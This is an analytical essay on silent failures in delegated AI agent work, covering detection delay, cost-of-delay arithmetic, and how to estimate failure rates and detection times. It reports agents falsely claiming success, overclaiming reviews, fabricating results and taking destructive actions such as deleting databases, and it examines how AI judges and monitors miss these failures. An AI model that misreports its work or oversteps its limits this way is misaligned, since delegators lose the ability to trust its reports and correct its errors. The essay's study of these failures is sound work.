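# Silent failures in delegated AI work: how the time to discovery changes what delegation is worth and how much checking pays

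## What a silent failure is and why its timing matters

A *silent failure* in delegated AI work is a wrong or missing result that raises no signal to the delegator, the person who handed over the work. The task looks finished, so the delegator moves on. Days or months later, somebody finds a wrong figure in a budget, or looks for a backup and learns that the backup job never ran. The harm depends heavily on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. A colleague who catches the wrong figure the same afternoon can simply correct it, but if a company has set its prices by that figure for three months, dealing with the effects of those prices will take more work than correcting the figure. Anyone who hands work to AI systems therefore has to consider how long a failure could go unnoticed, both when choosing which tasks to hand over and when deciding how much to check.

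### Handing work to an agent

An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The user states a goal, such as finding out why a checkout page loads slowly and fixing it. A language model turns the goal into a plan and revises it along the way, and the software around the model lets it run code, edit files and use other programs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology lab, Passi and Singh argue that users delegate discretion as well as action. The agent decides how to do the job, and the result may not show the shortcuts it took or the assumptions it made.

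The jobs people delegate to AI have become long. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation nonprofit METR updates as new models come out. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to how long the humans took, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the updated measure, the best models now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

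The one-week figure is uncertain. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, and the trend holds for work with a checkable answer. Faisal also cites a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam found that agents reach an 80% success rate on real workplace tasks only up to a length of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times higher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of longer research tasks, which take two to four hours, without human help.

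People still delegate long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks a few days long, and researchers who often run several agent sessions at once. According to METR, agents also tend to work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Someone who starts three agents in the morning may come back in the afternoon to several days' worth of work that nobody has looked at. Reading the whole record would use up much of the time saved. Passi and Singh mention a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

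### Loud failures and silent ones

Some agent failures are impossible to miss. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database and all its backups in nine seconds. An application stops working without its database, so people notice this kind of failure almost at once. But how soon people notice a failure depends on the circumstances, not its severity. If the agent had run the same command on an archive that nobody opens until next year's audit, the failure would have been silent.

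*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the best record of silent failures. It describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of running Wu's personal-assistant system, which has about 40 scheduled jobs. One job had passed its tests and appeared in the system's official list of jobs, but it never ran because adding it to the scheduler depended on someone remembering to do so. A job that doesn't run writes no log, so there was no sign of the failure. In another incident, an error message got into the data that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest.

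Frontier models make errors of this kind too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the ordinary work of their research institute. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, capped the length of their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had no reason to doubt this false finding.

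Wu counts a failure as silent when an error signal exists in the system but never reaches a human in a form they can act on. This definition seems right, because a warning nobody reads is no more useful to the delegator than no warning. One component in Wu's system fell back to a degraded mode for five days and logged the change, but nobody read the log line.

A *false success* is a silent failure in which the agent reports that the task is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that closed by confirming a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database had no record of one. A crash, a refusal or a handoff to a human would have left the case visibly open. Wu's unscheduled job was a silent failure but not a false success, because no agent had reported a completed run.

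One case from the biology lab is borderline under this definition because the agent's method was wrong but its answer was acceptable. The lab asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within tolerance and the team at first believed that the agent had succeeded. If the lab reused the procedure on a new recording, it could give a wrong answer, and there would be no known answer to compare against.

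### The life of a failure

Suppose the missing refund had happened at a real airline. The failure enters the work when the agent ends the conversation without recording the refund. It then passes any checks the airline makes, such as a supervisor skimming the transcript and finding a polite, confident closing message. Next, people rely on the result. The customer stops chasing the money and the airline treats the case as closed. Discovery comes when the customer reads a card statement and complains to someone who looks into it. The airline contains the failure by stopping the agent from handling refunds and searching for other affected customers. Finally, it repairs the damage by paying the customer, correcting the books and fixing the cause.

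*Detection delay*, written T, is the time from when a failure enters the work to when someone who can act on it knows of it. If a customer notices missing money, for example, the delay continues until an employee with the power to pay knows of it. T excludes repair time, but published durations sometimes combine the two. In the longest incident in Wu's record, a backup failed for 60 days, but for weeks of that time the operator knew of the problem and was working through six wrong explanations. Wu's general impression is that silent failures take 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair. The record includes only failures that had stayed silent for a while, which pushes that ratio up.

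Work can be checked before or after it goes into use. *Review before use* means checking an individual output before anyone relies on it, as when an engineer reads an agent's code before merging it. A check's *detection probability*, written d, is the chance that it finds a failure if one is present. A review with a d of 0.8 misses one failure in five. An *escaped failure* passes the checks made before use, so only later checks or events can reveal it.

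A *standing fault* is an error in a process that keeps producing bad outputs until somebody finds it, whereas a *one-off fault* affects a single output. *Periodic inspection* means checking a running process at intervals to find standing faults. If the airline's agent misread one booking, the missing refund is a one-off fault. If the agent's refund tool has lost its permission to write to the database, that is a standing fault, and every refund since that day is missing. The first complaint looks the same either way, so containment has to include a search through earlier cases. Checks can also have standing faults. In Wu's system, 67 automated checks passed for months because they ran an empty piece of code. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking what a new check was meant to test and finding that the check still passed.

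If nobody checks an output, a failure stays hidden until later events reveal it. *Feedback latency* is the time it takes for events to show whether an output was right. It is seconds for code that won't compile, perhaps a billing cycle for a refund, and years for a choice of research direction. The time to discovery, T, can be shorter than this if a check finds the failure first, or longer if the bad news reaches only people who can't act on it.

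Agents are probably weaker at tasks where feedback is slow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to reinforcement learning, a method of training on rewarded attempts. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR has only a few such tasks, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that agents are less dependable on some of the work where mistakes take longest to surface.

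### What happens while nobody knows

The *cost-of-delay curve* gives the total cost of one failure as a function of its detection delay. It can rise for two reasons. The simpler one is that the harm continues. The airline customer goes without the money for another week. A standing fault also affects more people over time. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent saved its notes in a file that the system reserved for control messages, and for the next 13 hours every message from the user got an empty reply. Not all harm continues, though. A wrong figure in a talk does no further harm once everyone has forgotten the talk.

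The curve also rises because other work builds on the error. Passi and Singh describe a mistake that can occur when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. Every label then lands one video frame away from the movement it describes, but the code runs and the plot looks plausible. Anything the lab computes from those labels has the same shift, so correcting the mistake in the first week means redoing much less work than correcting it after the paper is published. When agents read their own or each other's output, they can start building on an error within the hour. Wu's system once stored an automated alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model's reply included invented instructions for changing the computer's security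 settings.

A third effect of delay is that the delegator learns late that the agent is unreliable. This is harder to show on the curve because it affects tasks other than the one that failed. Until the failure is discovered, the delegator counts the task as a success, and a run of apparent successes is a reason to delegate more and check less. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users grow complacent. They don't measure the effect, but delay would plausibly strengthen it. Late discovery is also less useful because, with models improving at the pace METR reports, a failure that surfaces after six months may be evidence about an agent the team has already replaced.

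### A running example

The numbers here are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A company has an agent do 100 similar tasks a week.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of one task done by hand | $200 |
| Cost of one task done by the agent | $10 |
| Share of the agent's tasks that fail silently | 3% |
| Cost of repairing one failure | $300 |
| Added cost for each week a failure stays undiscovered | $400 |

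The $10 covers running the agent but not reviewing its work. The example treats each failure as a one-off fault and assumes that work done by hand contains no silent failures, which makes human work look better than it is. The $400 a week covers continuing harm and other work that builds on the error, but not what the company loses by trusting the agent for too long. The cost-of-delay curve is a straight line, 300 + 400T dollars with T in weeks, so a failure discovered after two weeks costs $1,100. Real curves can bend or jump, for instance at a filing deadline.

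On average, three of each week's hundred results are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which ones. The 3% is an assumed round number, but it isn't far-fetched. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and found that 616 (6.2%) ended in false success.

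## Estimating how often an agent fails silently

The company in the running example assumes that 3% of its agent's tasks fail silently. A real delegator has to estimate this figure. Two numbers are usually at hand, the agent's pass rate on tests and its own reports of success, but neither measures the share of all tasks whose results are wrong and look right. That share is a product:

silent failure rate = share of tasks that fail × share of failures that look right

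For example, 17.5% of Advani's customer-service conversations failed, and 35.6% of those failures were false successes, which gives the 6.2% rate.

An agent can fail less often than another while a larger share of its failures are silent. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models wrote computer-aided design (CAD) code to build mechanical parts from written specifications. Geometry software measured each part, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own report or an AI judge. Working in a single pass, DeepSeek V3.2 failed 25 of 39 attempts. Seven of those failures were silent, meaning that the agent declared a valid-looking part finished although it broke the specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only four times, but all four failures were silent. Sonnet is still the better choice because its silent failure rate was 10%, against 18% for DeepSeek.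 Ranking the two models only by the share of their failures that were silent would wrongly put DeepSeek first.

### Work that passes its tests

A test failure rate can overstate how often an agent fails silently, because it also counts obvious failures. Across four models, 36% of the single-pass CAD attempts failed, but only 14.1% (22 of 156) failed silently. Most of the other failures were obvious because the code built no valid part.

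Tests can also pass when the work is wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It was supposed to update a pull request that tracked a branch in the contributor's copy of the repository, but it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request did not change.

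Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, the software that runs a model as an agent or a team of agents. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Of the 1,030 runs with valid output, 252 passed the functional tests but were flagged by automated security checks, and manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. In 82 cases the agent had left out a protection the task required, in 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it had added a defence that an attacker could get around. One agent had to repair code that built shell commands from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

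Some of the frameworks include a reviewer agent, but these reviewers rarely flagged the confirmed flaws. This is partly a selection effect, because any flaw that a reviewer caught and the agents fixed would not be among the 170.

Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but that isn't an estimate for any wider set of tasks. Bai and colleagues chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular failure patterns, which probably raises the share, and they read only the flagged patches, which lowers it. The cases also overlap heavily, since 107 come from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness.

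*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks by models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two annotators independently looked for the first decision in each run that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. In 69.5% of the runs with such a mistake, the agent never solved the task. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Not all of these failures were silent to the delegator, because an agent can end on a sensible step and still report that it failed.

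The team also searched every run for unsafe actions and found 65, three quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Only 3 to 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two AI models audited them. A test of the requested result can't find this kind of damage, so a check also has to cover what else the agent changed.

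### Agents' own reports

An agent's claim of success is informative only if the agent makes it less often when it has failed than when it has succeeded. Advani tests this in a second data set using AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. When the agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately checks the state of the apps. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani excluded them. The other two had 1,879 failures with an explicit status, and wrote "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

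This 75.8% is a share of failures. The same two designs reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. False successes made up 41% of all 3,510 runs, a total that includes runs that stopped without any report. All 454 reports of failure were true, so a delegator could have trusted those but not the reports of success. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all far weaker than current ones, so these rates are out of date.

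Newer agents still declare success too readily, at least under difficult conditions. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports on web tasks altered to make them harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of their declarations were also wrong. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. Real services can mislead agents similarly by returning a reply that looks successful but doesn't answer the request, which *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls a silent API failure.

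Agents also misreport how much work they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files each model opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, opening every file in 47 of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed full coverage in another 39.

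An agent can skip a file, falsely claim a full review and still find everything that matters. This kind of overclaiming is therefore different from false success, and a user can't convert its rate into a rate of wrong results. However, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

### Why AI judges miss false successes

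A common remedy is to have a second model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer-service conversations and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65.

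The judges appear to have relied on the agent's wording. They rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. In a false success, the agent uses those same confident phrases. But the wording of the last message can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed that message, the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose only from 0.576 to 0.640. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, produced a score of 0.632.

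The transcripts did contain information that helped identify false successes. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies found 72% of them when limited to flagging 10% of conversations, compared with 13% for the best judge. The classifier needed labelled examples, and its performance dropped when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the judges saw only the sequence of actions and scored at most 0.54. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the test set contained false successes and admitted failures but no real successes. A perfect judge would have called every run a failure and scored about 0.5.

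The judges in Advani's tests are also fairly old. Rahman and colleagues tested newer ones on a related task, deciding whether a long run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed software runs, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound runs but caught just 32% of the flawed ones. When asked to identify the first mistake, no judge was right on more than a third of the software or terminal runs.

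### How much of a monitor's skill is transcript length

A monitor can score well without identifying what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using 660 customer-service runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in 64 of them. Ranking the runs by transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.640, and ranking them by number of steps gave 0.716. An AI judge that read the full transcripts scored 0.433 and called 99% of the runs failures.

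The best detector, which compared the model's internal activations with those from successful runs, scored 0.787. After the researchers statistically removed the effect of transcript length, its score fell to 0.679, which cut its lead over guessing by more than a third. Length isn't a dependable signal either, because failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. Advani compared the word-frequency classifier with AI judges but not with transcript length, so it's unclear how much of that classifier's lead also comes from length.

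Position similarly affects attempts to find the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labelling rule marks the point of giving up as the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and could confirm a step that made the goal unreachable in only 11.1% of 596 failures. Rahman and colleagues' labels don't have this problem, because the first mistakes they mark are spread across the runs. In terminal runs, the median first mistake was at step 7 and the median length was 24 steps.

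A monitor that detects failures better than chance can still give a poor estimate of how often an agent fails. With its threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, Naagarajan and Streif's detector would be right in 25% of its alerts if 5% of runs fail, and in 6% if 1% fail. It would therefore catch about 63% of failures. On the 100 weekly tasks in the running example, it would raise about 12 alerts, about two of them for real failures.

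In principle, the company could correct for this. If a monitor has detection probability d and wrongly flags a share f of good results, then:

failure rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

A small error in f causes a large error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose d is 0.63, the true failure rate is 3%, and the company believes f is 10% when it is really 12%. The formula then gives 6.7%, more than double the true rate. The company can determine d and f accurately only by checking a sample of its own tasks, and that sample would already give it the failure rate.

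### Estimating one's own rate

The direct method is to draw a random sample of tasks and check each result against something other than the agent's account of it.

1. List every task requested in a recent period, working from the requests and not from the agent's logs. The logs would omit a job that never ran, like the one in Wu's system.
2. Decide what counts as a wrong result before looking at any. In the CAD study, 10 of 14 disagreements between a human expert and the measuring program came from one bracket, whose specification could mean a base 40 or 48 millimetres deep.
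3. Choose tasks with a random number generator. Counting only the failures that people already know about gives too low a rate, because others may still be undiscovered.
4. Check each result against an independent record. For a refund this could be the payment processor's ledger, for a backup an attempt to restore it, and for a figure in a report a fresh calculation from the raw data. Look for unrequested changes as well.
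5. Count the results that were wrong and raised no signal. Keep a separate count of the loud failures.

Suppose the company draws 200 of last quarter's 1,300 tasks and finds six silent failures. Its estimate is 3%, but another sample of 200 would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well when failures are few, shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. For an observed share p in a sample of n tasks, its two ends are:

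(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, p = 0.03 and n = 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. At 100 tasks a week, the company could have anywhere from one or two silent failures a week to about six. Checking four times as many tasks (800) and finding 24 failures would roughly halve the interval's width, to between 2.0% and 4.4%. Finding no failures in 200 tasks wouldn't show that the rate is zero, but a useful rule puts the upper limit at about 3/n, here 1.5%.

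The interval accounts only for sampling error, but the checks can also be wrong. If they catch 80% of real failures, six observed failures suggest about 7.5 real ones, or 3.75%. If they also wrongly fail 1% of good results, about two of the six are false alarms. Rodrigues and colleagues found both kinds of error in their own measuring program. When they made its tests stricter, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail, revealing 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set. An engineer who reviewed parts without seeing the program's verdicts also overturned 3 of 18 silent failures, excluding the ambiguous bracket. A company can run a similar check by having a second person re-examine every apparent failure and a few of the apparent successes.

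The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If all six came from a refund tool that had lost its write permission, they share one cause, and next week's rate depends mainly on whether anyone repairs the tool. Repeated tasks cause a milder version of the problem. The 156 single-pass CAD attempts covered only 13 different tasks. The Wilson formula would give an interval from 9.5% to 20.4% for their 22 silent failures, but Rodrigues and colleagues treated whole tasks as the units and got 5.8% to 24.4%. The company can do the same with customers or types of task by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from its sample and measuring how much the rate varies.

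### What benchmark rates cannot tell a particular user

Published rates are easier to get than a sample of 200 tasks, but they differ too much to replace one. The first three rows below come from Advani's data and the last two from the CAD study.

| Setting | Silent failures found | Share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline and retail customer service | about 600 of 5,826 | 10.3% |
| Telecom customer service | 15 of 4,050 | 0.4% |
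| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,425 of 3,510 | 41% |
| CAD parts, single pass | 22 of 156 | 14.1% |
| CAD parts, agent must measure before finishing | 5 of 156 | 3.2% |

The silent failure rate was about 25 times lower on the telecom tasks than on the airline and retail tasks, although the same eight model families were used. In the telecom simulation, the customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed. Advani suggests that this discouraged false success but points out that other differences could explain the lower rate, since only one domain allowed such a check. The share of customer-service failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a company can learn little about the model it uses from an average across models.

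The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In the last row of the table, the agent saw measurements of its part, and the software accepted a claim of completion only after the agent had seen measurements of the final version. When Rodrigues and colleagues kept the measurements but dropped this rule, silent failures rose from 5 to 14 of 156. A company that changes one setting in its agent software could therefore make even its own past estimate obsolete, not just a published one.

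Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks whose results a program can check, so they largely leave out work without a clear right answer, where a wrong result may be most likely to go unnoticed. Whether a failure is silent also depends partly on the user. Someone who only looks at a picture of a part can miss a wrong bolt pattern that another user would discover when trying to bolt the part on.

A benchmark rate can still help a company decide how many tasks to sample. If the most similar published setting has a rate of 10%, 200 tasks should contain about 20 silent failures, enough for a usable estimate. At the telecom rate of 0.4%, the same sample would probably contain one or none, and the company would learn little more than that its rate is low.

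## Measuring how long failures stay hidden

Even if the company in the running example knew that 3% of its agent's tasks fail silently, it couldn't say what those failures cost without knowing how long they stay hidden. That time is harder to measure than the failure rate, because somebody has to find the failure and then work out when it happened. A few incident records give both dates. Studies of code repositories cover far more work, but they record when somebody changed the code. The change can come long after somebody noticed a problem, or be unrelated to one.

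### Twenty-two incidents in one system

Wu's record of a personal-assistant system, the source of several earlier examples, is also the most detailed evidence on how long silent failures last. It includes every incident between April 9 and June 2, 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all the automated indicators stayed green, and ended with a full written analysis. These 22 incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu groups them by how the error escaped notice.

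| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Silence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The live computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | Hours to weeks | Malformed text killed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for 7 days |
| The code made a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 | Days | A program read a model's answers in groups of three lines, so one missing line put later text in the wrong fields |
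| Software swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | Hours to days | A digest failed two days running with a generic error code that hid the real cause, a used-up quota |
| The system turned the error into plausible output | 4 | Hours to days | An evening digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Someone skipped a setup step, or a diagnostic tool gave a false all-clear | 8 | Up to 60 days | Tools for investigating a failed backup lacked permission to look, and their empty results passed for normal ones |

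The durations are approximate. One of the four cases of plausible output, a weekly review that had fallen back to printing leftover headings, got past casual inspection for weeks, longer than the "hours to days" in the table. The 60 days include the weeks when the operator already knew about the failed backup.

Wu argues that how long a failure stays hidden depends on how far the fault is from anyone or anything that could observe it, and hardly at all on how complicated the code is. Tests and the next run soon expose an ordinary coding error. The faults that lasted for weeks were in places where no test ran, such as the step between finishing a job and scheduling it. Wu's argument is plausible but close to true by definition, since a fault counts as distant from observers partly because nobody has observed it.

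People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing that something seemed wrong, such as a digest that looked shallow or a daily analysis that hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks kept passing during most of the incidents. This understates the tests' value, because a bug that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The 70% is also an impression rather than an exact count, and it comes from an unusually attentive operator who set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the system purely as a user. At a company where people file the agent's output without reading it, the same failures would probably have lasted longer.

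The 67 empty checks kept passing because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field of a file. In another case, a summary counted only the checks that had reported a failure, so it left out checks that crashed, and the audit reported no problems. A long run of passes is therefore poor evidence that nothing was wrong during that time, unless somebody has confirmed that the checks can fail.

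Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, it had no relevant check because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. Wu also found that the checks added after each incident would at least partly prevent the same kind of failure from happening again in 13 of the 15 cases.

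So the audit did not shorten the first occurrence of a new kind of failure, but it probably shortened or prevented the second. The 13 is a judgement about what the new checks would do, and nobody observed 13 repeat failures being stopped. Some direct evidence suggests that repairing a single instance isn't enough. Two days after Wu fixed a missing import statement in one program, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Wu reports no recurrences of any problem that the system now scans for across all its code, though the follow-up lasted only weeks.

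All of this evidence comes from one system on one computer. Wu and the AI model Claude ran the system and classified the incidents themselves, with no independent reviewer, and Claude drafted the paper. Wu acknowledges the risk of bias and doesn't claim that the durations or percentages apply elsewhere. The system had been running only since early March, so no failure found by June 2 could have been silent for more than about three months. That record is too short to show how common six-month silences are, though it can show that two-month silences happen.

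### Other incidents with dates

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. According to Lemkin, the agent had been inventing data and test results before the deletion. The invented results were harder to notice than the deletion because they looked like progress. It isn't clear when the fabrication began, so how long it stayed hidden is hard to measure.

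Version-control histories give better dates, since they record when each change entered a project and when somebody repaired it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, trace several mistakes by AI coding tools this way. The coding agent Devin added a function call with an undefined variable to Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool. Anyone who ran that part of the program would get an error, but a maintainer fixed it only after 42 days. GitHub Copilot made a similar mistake in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. It replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the broken code stayed for more than three weeks.

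Both mistakes produce an error when the code runs, so they stay hidden only until somebody uses that part of the program. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote code that would have produced no error in normal use, but it inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands. A maintainer rewrote it several weeks later. In Stirling-PDF, by contrast, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. The title of the fix mentions a linting error, which suggests that an automated style check had flagged the variable.

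These periods run from the day the mistake entered the project to the day of the repair. The maintainer learned of the mistake sometime in between, so 42 days is an upper limit on the detection delay in the Firecrawl case. Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so averaging them would not give a typical delay.

Surveys in which companies report their own AI failures don't help much either. Respondents can report only the failures they know about, and they rarely give dates. Vendors that sell monitoring or code-analysis tools also have a reason to publish alarming results.

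### Counting what remains in the code

Liu and colleagues also provide the largest count of AI mistakes that stay in place. They used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to check each file before and after 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI coding assistants. They then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were.

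The 22.7% figure is not the share of AI mistakes that are silent failures. Code smells, such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain, made up 89.3% of the problems introduced, and only 6.0% were correctness issues like the Firecrawl one. Manual checks on a sample of 99 suggest that about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms and that the label "still present" or "gone" was wrong about 15% of the time. Many of the remaining problems may not be hidden, since a maintainer can run the same free tools, see the warning and decide that it doesn't matter.

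The survival rates by age are more informative. Of the problems less than three months old, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If maintainers kept removing problems at a steady pace, a much smaller share of the old ones would be left. The figures are consistent with people removing most problems early and leaving the rest for a long time, though the comparison is rough because the older and newer groups involve different tools and projects.

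### Is agent-written code disposable?

Several studies measure how long code from agents lasts before anyone changes it, in response to a worry that projects merge such code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. That worry grew out of reports by GitClear, a code-analytics company, that developers were revising more of their new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. Those reports looked at total revisions across many projects, so they couldn't show that AI had written the revised lines.

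Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the idea on 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. They compared agent and human code within the same projects using a hazard ratio, where a value below 1 means that people change agent lines later than human lines. When every pull request counted equally, the ratio was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.93. When every line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated, and the ratio was 0.91, which was not distinguishable from 1. Neither result supports the view that agent code is disposable.

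Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories for about a year and also found no clear overall difference (ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent-written lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human-written lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The gap opened soon after the merge and then stayed about the same size.

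In November 2026, the team behind *Will It Survive?* showed how much such results depend on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of the analysis on their data, half of them on Devin and half on agents that a developer supervises more closely, mainly Copilot. For the supervised agents, 24 versions found that their code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no difference and one found that it lasted for less time. For Devin, even the direction of the estimate changed with what the analysis counted:

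| Unit of analysis for Devin's code | Hazard ratio against human code |
| --- | --- |
| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| Each line counts once, largest pull request left out | 1.42 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |

The first two ratios are so far apart because a single pull request contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people rarely changed them.

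The result for Devin also depended on how the team handled uncertainty. One commit often changes many lines in the same project, so those lines don't provide independent evidence. When the team treated them as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared Devin with human code across projects found that people changed Devin's code sooner. Only three did after the team allowed for the grouping, about as many as chance would produce. No version that compared code within projects found a difference for Devin, but only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, so this method could have detected only a very large difference, with a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13.

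The team also tried Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes on its own data. The ratio was 0.68 when the team identified bug fixes with keyword rules and 1.37 when it used language models, and neither result was statistically significant. The 49% is therefore not settled, though these results don't refute Xia and Miller, whose classifier matched human labels much better than the keyword rules did.

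### Why surviving code can still be wrong

These survival times measure how long code goes unchanged, which can differ from how long failures stay hidden. After correcting for classification errors, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* estimates that only about one modifying commit in four fixes a defect, for agent and human code alike. A developer can also delete a faulty line while reorganising a file without learning that it was faulty, or know about a fault for months before repairing it.

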